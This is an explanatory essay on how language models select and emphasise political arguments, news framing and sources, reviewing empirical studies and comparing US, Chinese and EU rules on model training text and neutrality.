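In *Left, Right, or Center?*, Kennedy, Parker and colleagues (2026) tested whether instructions can overcome the pull towards neutral wording. They asked nine models for faithful, centrist, left-leaning and right-leaning summaries of 1,000 news articles, and had Gemini 3 Pro label the results. By Gemini's labels, GPT-5's summaries matched the requested slant 89 percent of the time when the prompt asked for left-leaning, but only 61 percent when it asked for right-leaning. For Grok 4, the figures were 95 and 83 percent. Gemini labelled most of the misses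 centrist.

At most about 44 percent of the models' summaries that were meant to be faithful received the same label as the source article. This is weak evidence of a drift towards the centre, because even on the original articles, the best model matched the labels only 48 percent of the time. The steered summaries are better evidence, since copying the source can't explain why a model doesn't fully follow an explicit instruction. Kennedy and colleagues suspect that cautious safety training is the cause, which fits Grok's results, but they didn't compare versions of a model with and without it.

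### When the headline changes the judgement

Copying is easiest to detect when researchers keep the event the same and change only how it is presented. Zhou and Zhang (2026) did this with Chinese headlines in *Framing-Induced Vulnerability in Large Language Models*. They first examined 63,926 headlines published between January and September 2026 by Xinhua, China News Service and the regional site Jingchu Net, and graded them on five levels, from plain description to combinations of several kinds of manipulation. The top two levels, which include suspense and threats, made up 6.8 percent of Xinhua's headlines, 10.1 percent of China News Service's and 17.2 percent of Jingchu Net's. Health headlines reached these levels most often, at 25.2 percent. Numbers chosen to shock were the most common device.

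The experiment used five headlines for each of 30 real and 30 invented events. One headline was objective, and the others used a negative verb, emotional wording with an approximate number, a positive angle or a passive construction. Four Chinese-built models, DeepSeek, MiMo, Dots and LongCat, rated how severe each event was and how misleading each headline was on five-point scales. Emotional headlines raised the severity ratings by 0.65 to 0.88 points compared with objective ones, and positive headlines lowered them by 0.34 to 0.52. The effects had the same direction in every model and were similar in size for real and invented events, so memorised news coverage can't easily explain them.

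A model that sees only a headline has some reason to respond to its tone, because alarming headlines often report something serious. Adding the article's text reduced the headline's effect on severity by 54 percent for MiMo, 64 for LongCat, 75 for DeepSeek and 80 for Dots, but didn't remove it in any of them. If these reductions apply to the emotional headlines, the remaining effect is roughly 0.2 to 0.35 points.

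When the article is available, a model doesn't have to infer the facts from the headline's tone. The remaining effect suggests the models copied some of the headline's framing, perhaps because they have learned to treat headlines as the most important part of a story. Zhou and Zhang give no confidence intervals for the individual effects, and rating an event is a different task from summarising it. Some headlines changed several things at once, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the emotional wording from that of the approximate number.

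The models also rated the emotional headlines as more misleading than the objective ones, yet their severity ratings still rose. Detecting a slant evidently doesn't cancel its effect. *Recognizing Is Not Reversing* (2026) describes a way to study this problem in rewriting, which is to change the framing of a news text while preserving the facts, then score a model's attempt to reverse the change. Because the original is known, the test can separate framing the model copied from framing it added.

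### Models' angles and journalists' angles

Journalists choose an angle on a source as well as shortening it. When a company announces a new drug, a reporter may write about its price, its side effects or the rival drug it copies, even if the press release barely mentions them. Choosing an angle is a harder test of news judgement than summarising, because the best angle may be one that the company tries to hide.

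*Do LLMs Plan Like Human Writers?* (Spangher, Peng and colleagues, 2024) compared the angles and sources that models suggested for covering press releases with those that journalists chose. The study drew on 250,000 press releases and 650,000 news articles about them, concentrating on articles that challenged the releases or put them in context. The models' suggestions were closer to the journalists' choices for angles than for sources, but were less creative on both.

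When a model suggests an unoriginal angle, it could be copying the press release or repeating an angle common in past coverage. Researchers could test which by giving the model two releases about the same event, one from the company and one from its critics. The model is following its source if its suggested angles change with the release, and is probably repeating common angles if they stay the same.

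*LLM-Assisted News Discovery in High-Volume Information Streams* (2025) found a similar limit to models' news judgement. The models' ratings of newsworthiness were usually within one point of people's, but the reporter who used the system found it less helpful for deciding whether an item was new or worth reporting time. Novelty depends on what other outlets have already published, which a model can't learn from the item itself.

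## What models emphasise in open answers, compared with the press

When a user asks whether cannabis should be legal, there is no source text to summarise, so which arguments appear and how much space each one gets depend on the model. Researchers have compared this emphasis with balanced lists of arguments, news coverage, election results and opinion polls, and their conclusions sometimes differ depending on the standard used.

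### Counting the arguments in an answer

Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan asked eight models 28 contested questions, such as whether to abolish capital punishment or subsidise journalism. They asked each question with word limits of 50, 100, 150, 200 and 1,000, and with no limit. They planned to collect five answers from each model to each version of a question, or 6,720 in total. Two models refused some questions about prostitution or choosing a baby's sex, which left 6,645 answers.

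The list of arguments came from ArgKP, a dataset in which a professional debater had summarised the main points on each side of each question. It contains 243 of these key points, 127 for the proposals and 116 against. Claude Haiku 4.5 checked whether each answer asserted a key point, raised it only to dismiss it, or left it out. In a sample of 200 cases, its verdicts matched one human annotator's 93.5 percent of the time and another's 93 percent of the time. The two annotators agreed with each other 90.5 percent of the time.

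The study measures salience in three main ways. Coverage is a mention rate that leaves out dismissed arguments. For key point a at word limit ℓ, with N answers, it is

coverage(a, ℓ) = (number of answers that assert a) / N

The priority measure uses the shortening method from research on summaries, and covers only the four shortest length limits. A key point is "core" if at least half the answers assert it at every limit, and "contextual" if at least half assert it at some limits but not all. It is "marginal" if some answers assert it but never as many as half, and "absent" if none do. These tiers have weights of 3, 2, 1 and 0.

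Elaboration is the share of an answer's words that express a key point:

λ(a) = S(a) / W, where S(a) = d(a) + Σ n(s)/k(s)

Here W is the length of the answer and d(a) is the number of words that express only a. The sum covers each passage s that expresses a along with other key points, with the passage's n(s) words divided equally among its k(s) key points. Hedges such as "some argue" don't count towards S(a). This measure leaves out the 50- and 100-word answers, which have little room to develop several arguments.

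Suppose a model answers a question about abandoning school uniforms, and the list has only four key points:

| Key point | Answers out of 5 that assert it, at 50, 100, 150 and 200 words | Average coverage | Tier (weight) | Words in one 150-word answer | Elaboration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniforms limit self-expression | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 1.00 | Core (3) | 30 | 0.20 |
| Uniforms are expensive | 0, 1, 3, 4 | 0.40 | Contextual (2) | 12 | 0.08 |
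| Uniforms reduce bullying | 2, 3, 5, 5 | 0.75 | Contextual (2) | 21 | 0.14 |
| Uniforms help pupils focus | 0, 0, 1, 2 | 0.15 | Marginal (1) | 9 | 0.06 |

The word counts for bullying and focus each include half of a six-word clause that makes both points.

Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan then placed the two sides of each question on a social axis, from libertarian to authoritarian, or an economic axis, from left to right, if the question fitted one. Nineteen questions fitted the social axis and nine the economic axis, including two that fitted both. A model's tilt measures how far its emphasis favours one end of an axis, and can be read as the difference between the scores for the two ends divided by their total. In the example, the two arguments against uniforms count as libertarian and the two in favour as authoritarian, so the coverage tilt is (1.40 − 0.90)/(1.40 + 0.90), or 0.22. Calculated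 the same way, the priority tilt is 0.25 and the elaboration tilt is 0.17.

With two key points on each side, a model that treated all four alike would have a tilt of zero. The real list has slightly more key points on the libertarian and left-wing sides, so equal treatment would produce tilts of 0.040 on the social axis and 0.063 on the economic axis, which the study uses as its baseline.

### A libertarian and left-wing tilt

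All eight models were more libertarian than the baseline on all three measures. They were also further left than the baseline, except that Grok 4 fell slightly below it on economic coverage. The table shows how far each model's tilt was above the baseline:

| Model | Social priority | Social elaboration | Economic coverage | Economic priority | Economic elaboration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.202 | 0.113 | 0.075 | 0.055 | 0.191 |
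| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.322 | 0.175 | 0.102 | 0.116 | 0.314 |
| GPT-4o | 0.305 | 0.276 | 0.162 | 0.157 | 0.373 |
| Grok 4 | 0.261 | 0.185 | −0.048 | 0.026 | 0.098 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.230 | 0.141 | 0.179 | 0.159 | 0.280 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 0.251 | 0.254 | 0.167 | 0.174 | 0.278 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.272 | 0.161 | 0.181 | 0.146 | 0.254 |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.274 | 0.198 | 0.121 | 0.099 | 0.202 |

The average elaboration tilt before subtracting the baseline was 0.23 on the social axis and 0.31 on the economic axis. This means libertarian arguments got roughly 61 percent of the words spent on both sides' key points on the social axis, and left-wing arguments got roughly 66 percent on the economic axis. Equal treatment would give them 52 and 53 percent.

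Models also left out many arguments. Even when answers could run to 1,000 words, no model asserted more than 58.4 percent of the key points on average. For each model, between a quarter and just over a third of the key points were never asserted in its answers of 200 words or fewer.

Models did not endorse every argument they included. In one answer, Grok 4 raised points on both sides of a proposed abolition, but brought up the case for abolition only to rebut it. Counting only the arguments that models asserted made every model's split of space more libertarian. It also moved the economic split further left for six models and slightly right for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.

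The first argument in an answer was libertarian 62.5 percent of the time on social questions and left-wing 57.3 percent on economic ones. This is weaker evidence of a political tilt, because every question names a proposal and a model may start with the case for it. Several of the proposals are libertarian, such as legalising cannabis or prostitution, so that alone could push the libertarian figure above 50 percent.

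The economic results rest on only nine questions, which makes them less certain than the social ones. The study's error estimates come from repeating the same questions, so they don't show how much the results would change with different questions. Grok 4's economic tilt was small enough to be doubtful even by those estimates.

The baseline also treats every key point as equally deserving of space. One listed argument for keeping women out of combat is that they can't overcome physical, emotional or mental barriers. A model could reasonably give this less space than the case for judging each soldier by the same tests, but the comparison would still count the difference as a tilt. Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan say they measured emphasis, not whether the arguments are sound.

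The study did not trace the tilt to training text. It used the models' standard programming interfaces, so live web search is an unlikely cause, but pretraining or post-training could be responsible. Qwen, Kimi and GLM, which come from Chinese developers, tilt in the same direction as the American models, at least in English. Shared web text or training on one another's answers could explain this, as they could the models' similar estimates of the risk from AI. Another possible explanation is that raters in both countries prefer similar arguments.

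### Election answers and election news

Comparing chatbots with news coverage tests more directly whether models emphasise what the press does. In a 2026 study, Geiß compared the issues, candidates and parties that chatbots, search engines and news websites emphasised during Norway's 2025 election campaign. When asked conventional questions, the chatbots stressed very similar issues and candidates to the news sites. They differed mainly in their attention to parties. The news sites focused on the large ones, while the chatbots gave all the major parties roughly similar attention.

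The chatbot treated parties more evenly than the news, which focused on large ones, so it was not simply copying the news. Post-training for political balance could explain the difference, as could a tendency to answer election questions with a list of parties, which gives each party an entry.

When the prompt included personal details, such as the user's occupation or ideology, the chatbots' emphasis shifted considerably towards issues and parties specific to that query. A newspaper, by contrast, shows all its readers the same front page. Geiß warns that partisan users and chatbots could reinforce each other's selectivity, but found little influence so far. In a small survey of voters, few used chatbots, and the most common questions were conventional.

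*Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models before major elections* (Damião, Almeida and colleagues, 2026) covers the 2024 European Parliament elections in five countries and the 2024 US presidential election. The researchers asked neutral questions, such as "What is the best European party?", and counted which parties, politicians or issues came up in the answers. They compared the counts with polls, the previous election and press coverage. The European press sample contained about 21,500 news items from the two months before the vote.

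In the European test, ChatGPT mentioned radical-right parties more than expected from their poll numbers or past election results, but not more than expected from their press coverage. In every country except Poland, the press had already given these parties more attention than expected from their electoral strength. ChatGPT differed from press coverage mainly by mentioning Green parties more often, and it also mentioned them more than expected from most of the other benchmarks.

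Part of this pattern may come from how the parties were sorted into five political families. The outgoing Parliament had seven political groups, two of which (the European Conservatives and Reformists, and Identity and Democracy) counted as radical right. A list naming each group once would therefore give the radical right 29 percent of the mentions, compared with 20 percent if each family got an equal share. Such a list would also tend to favour smaller groups, which might help explain the extra mentions of the Greens.

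For the American test, the researchers expected neutral questions to bring up both main parties, so they added questions about issues. They also counted mentions of politicians and parties, but ChatGPT rarely named any. They used surveys to sort the issues by how much more each mattered to one party's voters than to the other's. ChatGPT gave less attention than the press to issues that mattered somewhat more to Republicans or much more to Democrats, and more attention to issues that mattered about equally to both or slightly more to Democrats. Overall, its emphasis was fairly close to the importance voters gave the issues.

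These results come from only 205 model answers, 128 in Europe and 77 in the United States, and the assistants refused some of the questions. A sample this small could easily miss a moderate gap between ChatGPT and the press, so finding no excess over press coverage is weak evidence that the two match. The comparison is also uneven, because the researchers took press mentions from headlines and web addresses but model mentions from whole answers.

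The systems are also old and far from what people use now. The main text says that the European test used GPT-4o, but an appendix lists GPT-3.5 and dates some of the answers to June 2025, a year after the election.

### When the assistant can search the web

When an assistant can search the web, a match between what it emphasises and what the press emphasises is much harder to interpret. An answer written from today's news reports will tend to stress what today's editors stressed, even if the model learned nothing about news judgement during training.

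A simple formula shows the problem. Let L be the rate at which a model would mention an issue from its training alone, R the rate in the pages it finds, and s the weight that the answer gives to those pages. The observed mention rate is then roughly

E = sR + (1 − s)L

Suppose that for immigration the model's learned rate L is 20 percent, R is 60 percent and s is 0.8. The share of answers that mention immigration, E, is then 52 percent, which is close to the press rate even though L is much lower. If press coverage shifts the following week and R drops to 10 percent, E falls to 12 percent. Training can't cause a change that fast unless the developer has also updated the model, so repeating the questions over several weeks would help separate the two influences.

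This problem affects the comparison between Copilot and ChatGPT. Copilot had live web access in the tests by Damião and colleagues, and its emphasis on American issues closely resembled that of Bing, which Microsoft also owns. ChatGPT had no web access, so its answers almost certainly did not draw on the campaign coverage used for comparison. Any resemblance to that coverage must come from older text, from post-training or from real features of European politics that appear in both. ChatGPT's answers are therefore more useful than Copilot's for studying inheritance from training text, even though there are few of them.

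The two products also differ in their instructions and possibly in their post-training, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of search. A better experiment would be to ask one model the same questions with search on and off. Researchers could then give it a fixed set of pages and vary which issues those pages emphasise.

Search adds another layer of selection, because an assistant reads only some of the news. In *Auditing LLM Editorial Bias in News Media Exposure*, Minici, Consonni and colleagues (2025) examined which outlets three web-connected models chose. For a week in May 2025, they asked GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash for the ten latest news articles on each of 24 topics, including the Gaza war and US tariffs, and compared the results with those from Google News.

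Google News returned about 20 different outlets per topic over the week, compared with 15 for Gemini, 13 for Claude and 11 for GPT-4o-mini. The difference between Google News and Gemini was not statistically significant. GPT-4o-mini also relied more heavily on a few outlets than Google News did. Across all topics, its Gini index was 0.78, compared with 0.61 for Google News. The index is 0 when every outlet appears equally often and approaches 1 when one outlet gets nearly all the appearances.

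The models also preferred different kinds of sources. News sites made up 94 percent of GPT-4o-mini's results but 74 percent of Claude's, which more often included government agencies and campaign groups such as Human Rights Watch. All three models used the New York Times and the Guardian less than Google News did. The Guardian's owner had announced a partnership with OpenAI three months earlier, so such a deal evidently didn't guarantee prominence. Compared with Google News, Claude and GPT-4o-mini chose slightly more right-leaning outlets and Gemini slightly more left-leaning ones.

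Minici and colleagues describe these patterns as editorial policies. The description fits the whole product, but it's less clear that the models themselves are responsible. Gemini's mix of sources was the closest to that of Google News, and Google makes both. This and Copilot's resemblance to Bing suggest that an assistant's choice of news depends heavily on the search system behind it. An outlet could also be missing from the results because its publisher blocks crawlers.

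Giving the models the user's age, sex, wealth or politics made no significant difference to the outlets they chose. Geiß found that personal details did change which issues and parties chatbots stressed. Both findings can be true, because a chatbot can draw on the same newspapers for two users but emphasise hospital funding for one and fishing quotas for the other.

People can also deliberately change what a connected assistant emphasises. NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems* describes a study of chatbots and the 2026 US election, in which the chatbots mostly cited news coverage. Models reproduced a party's position more coherently when campaign material, official records and the media framed it the same way. Its advice to campaigns was to make candidates' positions on specific issues clearer online to influence the answers. This can work without retraining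 if the assistant searches the web.

### Slant in essays, stories and songs

People often ask models to write something rather than answer a question. *IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, 2026) studied such requests using prompts based on real conversations. It combined 3,916 templates, such as a request for a blog post or a rap, with 212 political issues, and tested ten models with 1,000 of the templates. One of the ten, Llama 3.1 70B, also rated every text, including its own, on a five-point scale from highlighting only the issue's positive aspects to highlighting only its negative ones.

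This scale measures stance, but it comes closer to measuring emphasis than a questionnaire does, because the rating depends on which aspects of an issue a text highlights. However, every prompt still supplies the issue, as a questionnaire does.

Even when the prompt named an issue neutrally, each model took a single position in at least half of its texts on more than 70 percent of the issues. GPT-4o-mini did so on 180 of the 212. On 69 of those, its usual position was neutral or mixed, as it was for the ethics of abortion. On the other 111, it was favourable or unfavourable. Its texts were usually negative about domestic violence, a position hardly anyone would object to, but they were also usually positive about gender-inclusive language, on which Americans disagree.

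The prompt could usually override these defaults. GPT-4o-mini wrote mainly positive texts for 167 issues when asked to present them as good, and mainly negative ones for 197 when asked to present them as bad. But it often mentioned the other side without being asked. Across the ten models, the more positive the default texts about an issue were, the harder it was to get purely negative ones.

The models resembled one another closely, even across companies. They differed most on China's political system and internet restrictions, where Qwen and DeepSeek were less critical than the others. Either Chinese training text or Chinese developers' choices could produce that difference.

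Röttger and colleagues also compared the models with American voters on 20 issues, using answers from a website where volunteers state their opinions. They scored each party's voters from −1 to 1 by subtracting the share who opposed a policy from the share who supported it, and scored each model's texts the same way. On 17 of the 20 issues, the models were closer to Democratic than to Republican voters. The average distance was 0.27 from Democrats and 0.77 from Republicans.

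The direction of this result is fairly convincing for those 20 issues, but the distances are harder to interpret. Suppose 60 percent of voters support a policy and 40 percent oppose it, for a score of 0.2. A model that always wrote a mildly favourable text would score 1.0, because the method counts how many texts are favourable, not how strongly they argue. On the death penalty, Democratic voters were almost evenly divided, with a score of −0.04, while the models scored about −0.5. The models therefore wrote critical texts more consistently than Democrats held critical opinions, but the texts were not necessarily more extreme than a typical Democrat's opinions.

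The study can't determine what caused the slant either. The researchers suggest that a model might support same-sex marriage because its developer trained it to encourage fairness and kindness, without anyone intending it to agree with Democrats. The models date from 2024 and 2025. The researchers didn't compare the models' texts with opinion columns or news reports, so the slant could be stronger or weaker than that of the press, or about the same.

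### How the choice of baseline changes the verdict

One set of answers can look balanced or skewed depending on the baseline. Suppose an assistant gives a small party 20 percent of its mentions in a country with five parties:

| Baseline | Share it implies | Verdict on 20 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Equal attention to the five parties | 20% | No skew |
| Polls | 8% | Far too much attention |
| Press coverage | 30% | Too little attention |

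The Norwegian chatbots divided their attention more equally among the major parties than the news sites did, but they gave the smaller of these parties too much attention relative to their votes or press coverage. Likewise, ChatGPT's attention to the radical right in Europe looks excessive compared with the polls but ordinary compared with newspaper coverage.

Covering every key point equally favours the side with more points, which depends on how someone drew up the list. On abolishing nuclear weapons, ArgKP has two key points in favour and one against, so a model that covered all three equally would devote two-thirds of its coverage to arguments for abolition. Splitting the opposing point, about deterrence, into two would reduce that share to half. Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan's baseline accounts for the number of points on each side, which is why Grok 4's economic coverage is slightly to the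 right of the baseline but slightly to the left of zero, at 0.015.

Using the press as the baseline assumes that newsrooms' judgement is correct. A model that matched American newspapers on causes of death would pass this test while giving homicide a share of coverage many times larger than its share of deaths. Public opinion is a difficult baseline for a different reason, because it varies between countries and over time. The same essay on the death penalty could be close to the average view in one country and far from it in another.

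Ratings of news sources can disagree. Minici and colleagues found that Claude chose slightly less factual outlets than Google News did, according to Media Bias/Fact Check. But according to Wikipedia editors' list of reliable sources, all three models chose more reliable outlets than Google News did.

None of these baselines directly tests whether a model inherited its emphasis from its training text, because none of them describes that text. News is a small part of many corpora. After the quality filters that Wettig and colleagues studied, news articles made up only 4 to 7 percent of the text, far less than blogs and essays. A model could inherit the emphasis of such a corpus and still differ quite a lot from the newspapers.

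The right baseline for judging whether a model inherited its emphasis is the emphasis in its own training data. For most commercial models, only the developer could measure that. With OLMo 3's public data, researchers could count how often the documents make each of the 243 arguments in ArgKP, then compare those counts with the arguments the base model and the finished assistant raise. If the base model's emphasis matched the counts and the assistant's didn't, post-training would be the likely cause.

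## Whose editorial judgement a model should carry

Researchers can measure whether a model mentions homicide more often than heart disease, but whether it should depends on which standard of importance the model ought to follow. Suppose someone asks an assistant for the main dangers to life in their country. A model that followed the news might start with crime, one that followed mortality statistics would start with heart disease, and one that followed public concern would start with whatever people currently fear most.

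### Five standards for emphasis

Wikipedia's due weight rule gives each view space in proportion to its prominence in reliable published sources. OpenAI's rule for disputed topics is similar. The case for relying on professional journalism and reference works is that their editors check facts and publish corrections, which most people who write on the web do not. But accurate reports can still add up to a distorted picture, as American newspapers' coverage of homicide shows. Reference works can also misjudge what matters. The founder of the fact-checking site PolitiFact found no errors in Wikipedia's article about him, but thought it highlighted trivial events, underplayed larger ones and left out all criticism (Adair (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*).

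One reply is that a model could take its facts from newspapers and its sense of proportion from reference works, whose editors argue in public. This works less well for subjects where reference works rely heavily on news. *Epistemic Substitution* (2025) found that news supplied 55 percent of the citations in the average Wikipedia article on culture, so some of the press's emphasis probably carries over into those articles.

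Another standard is the public's spread of views. In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024), Taylor Sorensen and colleagues describe a "distributional" model, which gives different answers in the same proportions as a chosen population holds them. No small group of editors would then decide what matters. But the public can be wrong about facts, as most Americans were about crime in most of Gallup's surveys. And if the news sets the public's agenda, as McCombs and Shaw argued, a model that copied the public would partly be copying the press. Supporters can limit the standard to questions of value, such as how much liberty to give up for safety, but a question like "What are the main dangers?" involves both facts and values.

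Some researchers who study reporting bias, such as Shwartz and Choi, compare models with how often things really happen. In *Factfulness* (2018), Hans Rosling similarly urged readers to base their view of the world on statistics rather than dramatic news. Applying this idea to emphasis would mean giving topics space according to their real importance, but importance has no agreed unit. In the hypothetical country described earlier, heart disease causes 30 times as many deaths as homicide. If people who die of heart disease lose 10 years of life on average and homicide victims lose 45, heart disease causes only 6.7 times as many lost years. Counting fear, injustice or how easily a government could prevent each death would change the ratio again.

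This objection is weaker than it looks, because a standard can rule out some answers without identifying the right one. In the New York Times, terrorism's share of coverage was more than 18,000 times its share of deaths. Attacks cause harm beyond deaths, but that harm would have to be enormous to justify such a ratio.

Developers could offer many agendas instead of choosing one. Sorensen and colleagues call a model "steerable" if users can make it reflect a particular perspective, and Peter and colleagues favour many specialised models over a few general ones. This appeals because people differ in what they need, but most users never change a setting, so someone still has to choose the default. Users may also pick the agenda that flatters them. A developer could make the default itself plural, for example by having the assistant list the leading causes of death and then the dangers that worry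 people most. That makes answers longer, and the developer still decides which agendas to list.

The least demanding position is that developers should disclose their sources and methods and then choose as they like, leaving competition and outside criticism to correct poor choices. US and EU rules both rely partly on disclosure. But a list of sources doesn't reveal what a model emphasises, since filters, data mixtures and post-training can all change that. The best reply is that disclosure makes outside tests possible. Researchers were able to count arguments in OLMo 3's corpus only because its developers published it.

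### What follows if no selection is neutral

People on all sides of this dispute can appeal to the claim that no selection is neutral. The argument is that a 100-word answer leaves out nearly everything true about its subject, and choosing what to keep requires a standard of importance, which the facts alone don't supply.

Random selection still requires an editorial judgement, because the developer must choose what to sample. If a developer samples documents, an attack that two hundred sites describe gets two hundred chances of inclusion. If the developer samples events, it gets one. If the developer samples people and asks what concerns them, the attack's share depends on how many are worried about it. Each method gives each of its units an equal chance, but the three would produce different corpora. Training on the entire web doesn't solve the problem either, because people who publish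 more would have more influence.

Someone has to choose what a model emphasises, and calling the result "neutral" or "unfiltered" doesn't justify the choice. The developer should give a reason for it, such as that it suits the product's purpose. A medical assistant can reasonably mention rare but dangerous side effects before common mild ones, while a statistical yearbook should list the common ones first.

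Some selections are still better than others. "Jobs essentially unchanged" and "Employers cut 6,000 jobs" are both defensible headlines for November's report, but "Job market collapses" isn't. A summary of a drug trial that omits deaths to please the manufacturer is bad by any standard its readers would accept. People can also check whether a developer applies the same rule when the political sides are reversed, whether it is willing to publish the rule, and whether outsiders can get mistakes corrected. Selections can do better or worse on these tests, so partisanship isn't justified just because perfect neutrality is impossible.

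### American rules for models the government buys

On July 23, 2025, President Trump signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an executive order telling federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles (Federal Register, 2025). "Truth-seeking" means answering factual questions truthfully and acknowledging uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means not manipulating answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not intentionally build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user prompts those judgements or can readily see them.

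Because the rule includes the word "intentionally", a model that picked up its emphasis from newspapers without anyone planning it wouldn't clearly break it. But the order's description of DEI includes the "incorporation of concepts" such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. Read literally, this could count against a model that lists systemic racism as one of several proposed explanations for a gap in arrest rates. That would be a rule about salience, because merely raising an idea could count against the model. The order also names a doctrine associated with only one political side.

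The Brennan Center (2025), a law and policy institute, argued that the order would promote censorship and make AI less reliable. The order's reply is that the government should hesitate to regulate private models but may decide what it buys. That distinction is reasonable, but a company that sells one model to everyone may find it cheaper to change that model than to maintain a federal version. When he signed the order, Trump also urged all American companies, not just federal suppliers, to reject "poisonous Marxism" in their technology, according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025).

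The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) explained how to apply the order in December 2025. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) repeats both principles but drops the words "such as DEI". Agencies must ask vendors for four things:

- an acceptable use policy
- a summary document about the model, the system or its data
- guidance for users
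- a way to report answers that break the principles

An agency that wants more information can ask about pretraining and post-training, standing instructions, and the results of bias tests, such as paired political prompts. It can also ask whether the developer changed the model to comply with another country's rules. Neither list specifically includes the share of each source in the corpus or how often the model raises particular topics.

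Hickok (2026) objected that the guidance lets vendors evaluate themselves and applies little scrutiny to existing contracts. OMB does tell agencies to add the requirements to existing contracts where practicable, and in any case before using an option to extend them. The self-evaluation objection is harder to answer, because a vendor can choose tests on which its model does well. The guidance expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

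Agencies have since applied the principles in different ways. The Department of Energy (2026) told its buyers about the new requirements in a May 2026 letter. The General Services Administration (GSA), which manages purchasing for much of the government, wrote several drafts of a standard contract clause. Its March 2026 draft referred to DEI, while the June draft removed the reference but kept the principles (Crowell & Moring (2026), in *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*). Technology companies objected to parts of the clause, including the principles (Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*).

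The final version of GSA's AI contract clause took effect on October 19, 2026. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that it mostly drops the phrase "unbiased AI principles" and the ban on partisan judgements. Contractors must instead make "reasonable efforts" to build models that prioritise accuracy and objectivity. They have seven days to report changes that materially increase bias. The government can still test a model for "unsolicited ideological content", a phrase that could cover the topics a model raises without being asked. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (Wiley Rein, 2026) notes that formal rulemaking will follow, so the wording may change.

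One day after GSA's clause took effect, the Pentagon issued a memo with contract templates for applying the original principles and called compliance mandatory (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). A developer that sells to both civilian agencies and the military may therefore face two versions of the same policy.

### China's control of text and Europe's disclosure rule

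China regulates training text more directly. Its Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, require developers of public services to use lawful sources and to improve the truthfulness, accuracy, objectivity and diversity of their data. They also require services to uphold "core socialist values". A technical standard from February 2024 requires developers to check each source before collecting from it, and to reject it if more than 5 percent of its content is illegal or harmful. That category includes text that incites people to overthrow the socialist system or that damages the country's image. Human reviewers must also check at least 4,000 random items from the corpus, and 96 percent must pass. A national standard on the same subject took effect in November 2025.

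The 5 percent rule can remove far more than the text it targets. Suppose a forum has 100,000 posts, of which 6,000 criticise the government in forbidden ways. A developer who follows the rule discards the whole forum, including 94,000 posts about cooking, rents and football. If people who discuss politics freely also write about other subjects, the corpus loses that writing too.

Official bodies also supply text. In December 2023, the Cyber Security Association of China, an industry body under the internet regulator, released a basic Chinese corpus for training models. The online arm of the People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, has promoted a corpus of "mainstream values". Using such collections reduces developers' legal risk, which gives them a reason to adopt the state's selection even where no rule requires it. The state's emphasis can also enter a corpus through scripted news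 on the open web, as Waight and colleagues found.

The European Union's AI Act leaves the selection of training text to developers, but a company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU must publish a summary of the content it used. In the European Commission's template, from July 2025, companies name the main public datasets, state whether they used licensed data, and list the web domains from which they took the most text. Large companies must list the top 10 percent of domains, and smaller ones can list fewer. The duty has applied to new models since August 2025 and will apply to older ones from August 2027. The Commission gained the power to enforce it in August 2026.

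Such a list could cover most of a web corpus, because a few domains often supply most of the text. It would show, for instance, whether a model learned heavily from one broadcaster's site, but not how much weight each source had in the final mixture or how post-training changed the model.

### Musk's plan to rewrite the corpus

Some model owners want to change the training text itself. On June 20, 2025, Elon Musk, whose company xAI develops Grok, wrote that there was "far too much garbage" in models trained on uncorrected data (Ngo (2025), in *Elon Musk says he is using his AI tool Grok*). He planned to have Grok rewrite "the entire corpus of human knowledge", adding missing information and deleting errors, and then retrain Grok on the result. He also asked users of X, his social network, for "divisive facts" that were politically incorrect but true, as The Decoder's *Elon Musk wants to rewrite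 "the entire corpus of human knowledge"* reports.

Correcting errors before training is sensible, and every quality filter is meant to remove bad text. But a model that rewrites its own training text also determines what counts as missing, and those choices shape its next version. If the model wrongly leaves out an argument as unimportant, the next version is less likely to mention it and has less text that might correct the mistake. Asking for divisive facts adds another bias, even if every fact is true, because such facts are not representative of all facts.

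Grokipedia, the encyclopedia that xAI launched on October 27, 2025, gives some idea of what such rewriting does. It started with about 885,000 machine-generated articles, according to PPC Land's *Grokipedia halts edits on April 24*. Musk, who considered Wikipedia too liberal, said programmers had told Grok to go through Wikipedia's most popular articles and "add, modify, and delete". Grokipedia isn't itself a training corpus, and its existence doesn't show that xAI carried out the retraining, but any developer's crawler could collect its articles from the open web.

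*Wikipedia and Grokipedia* (2026), which compared articles on US politics, geopolitics and conspiracy theories, found that Grokipedia favoured controversial pages with a lot of editing activity and rewrote prominent topics more extensively. The people and events in each story stayed largely the same, but the language put more stress on conflict and moral judgement. Entman's definition of a frame includes the moral judgements it can promote, so Grok's changes in language reframed these stories.

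Grok also drew on different sources. *What did Elon change?* (2025) found that Grokipedia's first release was longer than Wikipedia, had more citations, and largely lifted Wikipedia's limits on source quality, most noticeably in articles on politicians and controversial topics. Some articles even cited conversations with Grok. *Epistemic Substitution* compared 1,000 pairs of articles and found that Grokipedia relied less on academic sources than Wikipedia did in every subject area. In science and technology, company sources made up 19 percent of Grokipedia's citations, compared with 11 percent of Wikipedia's.

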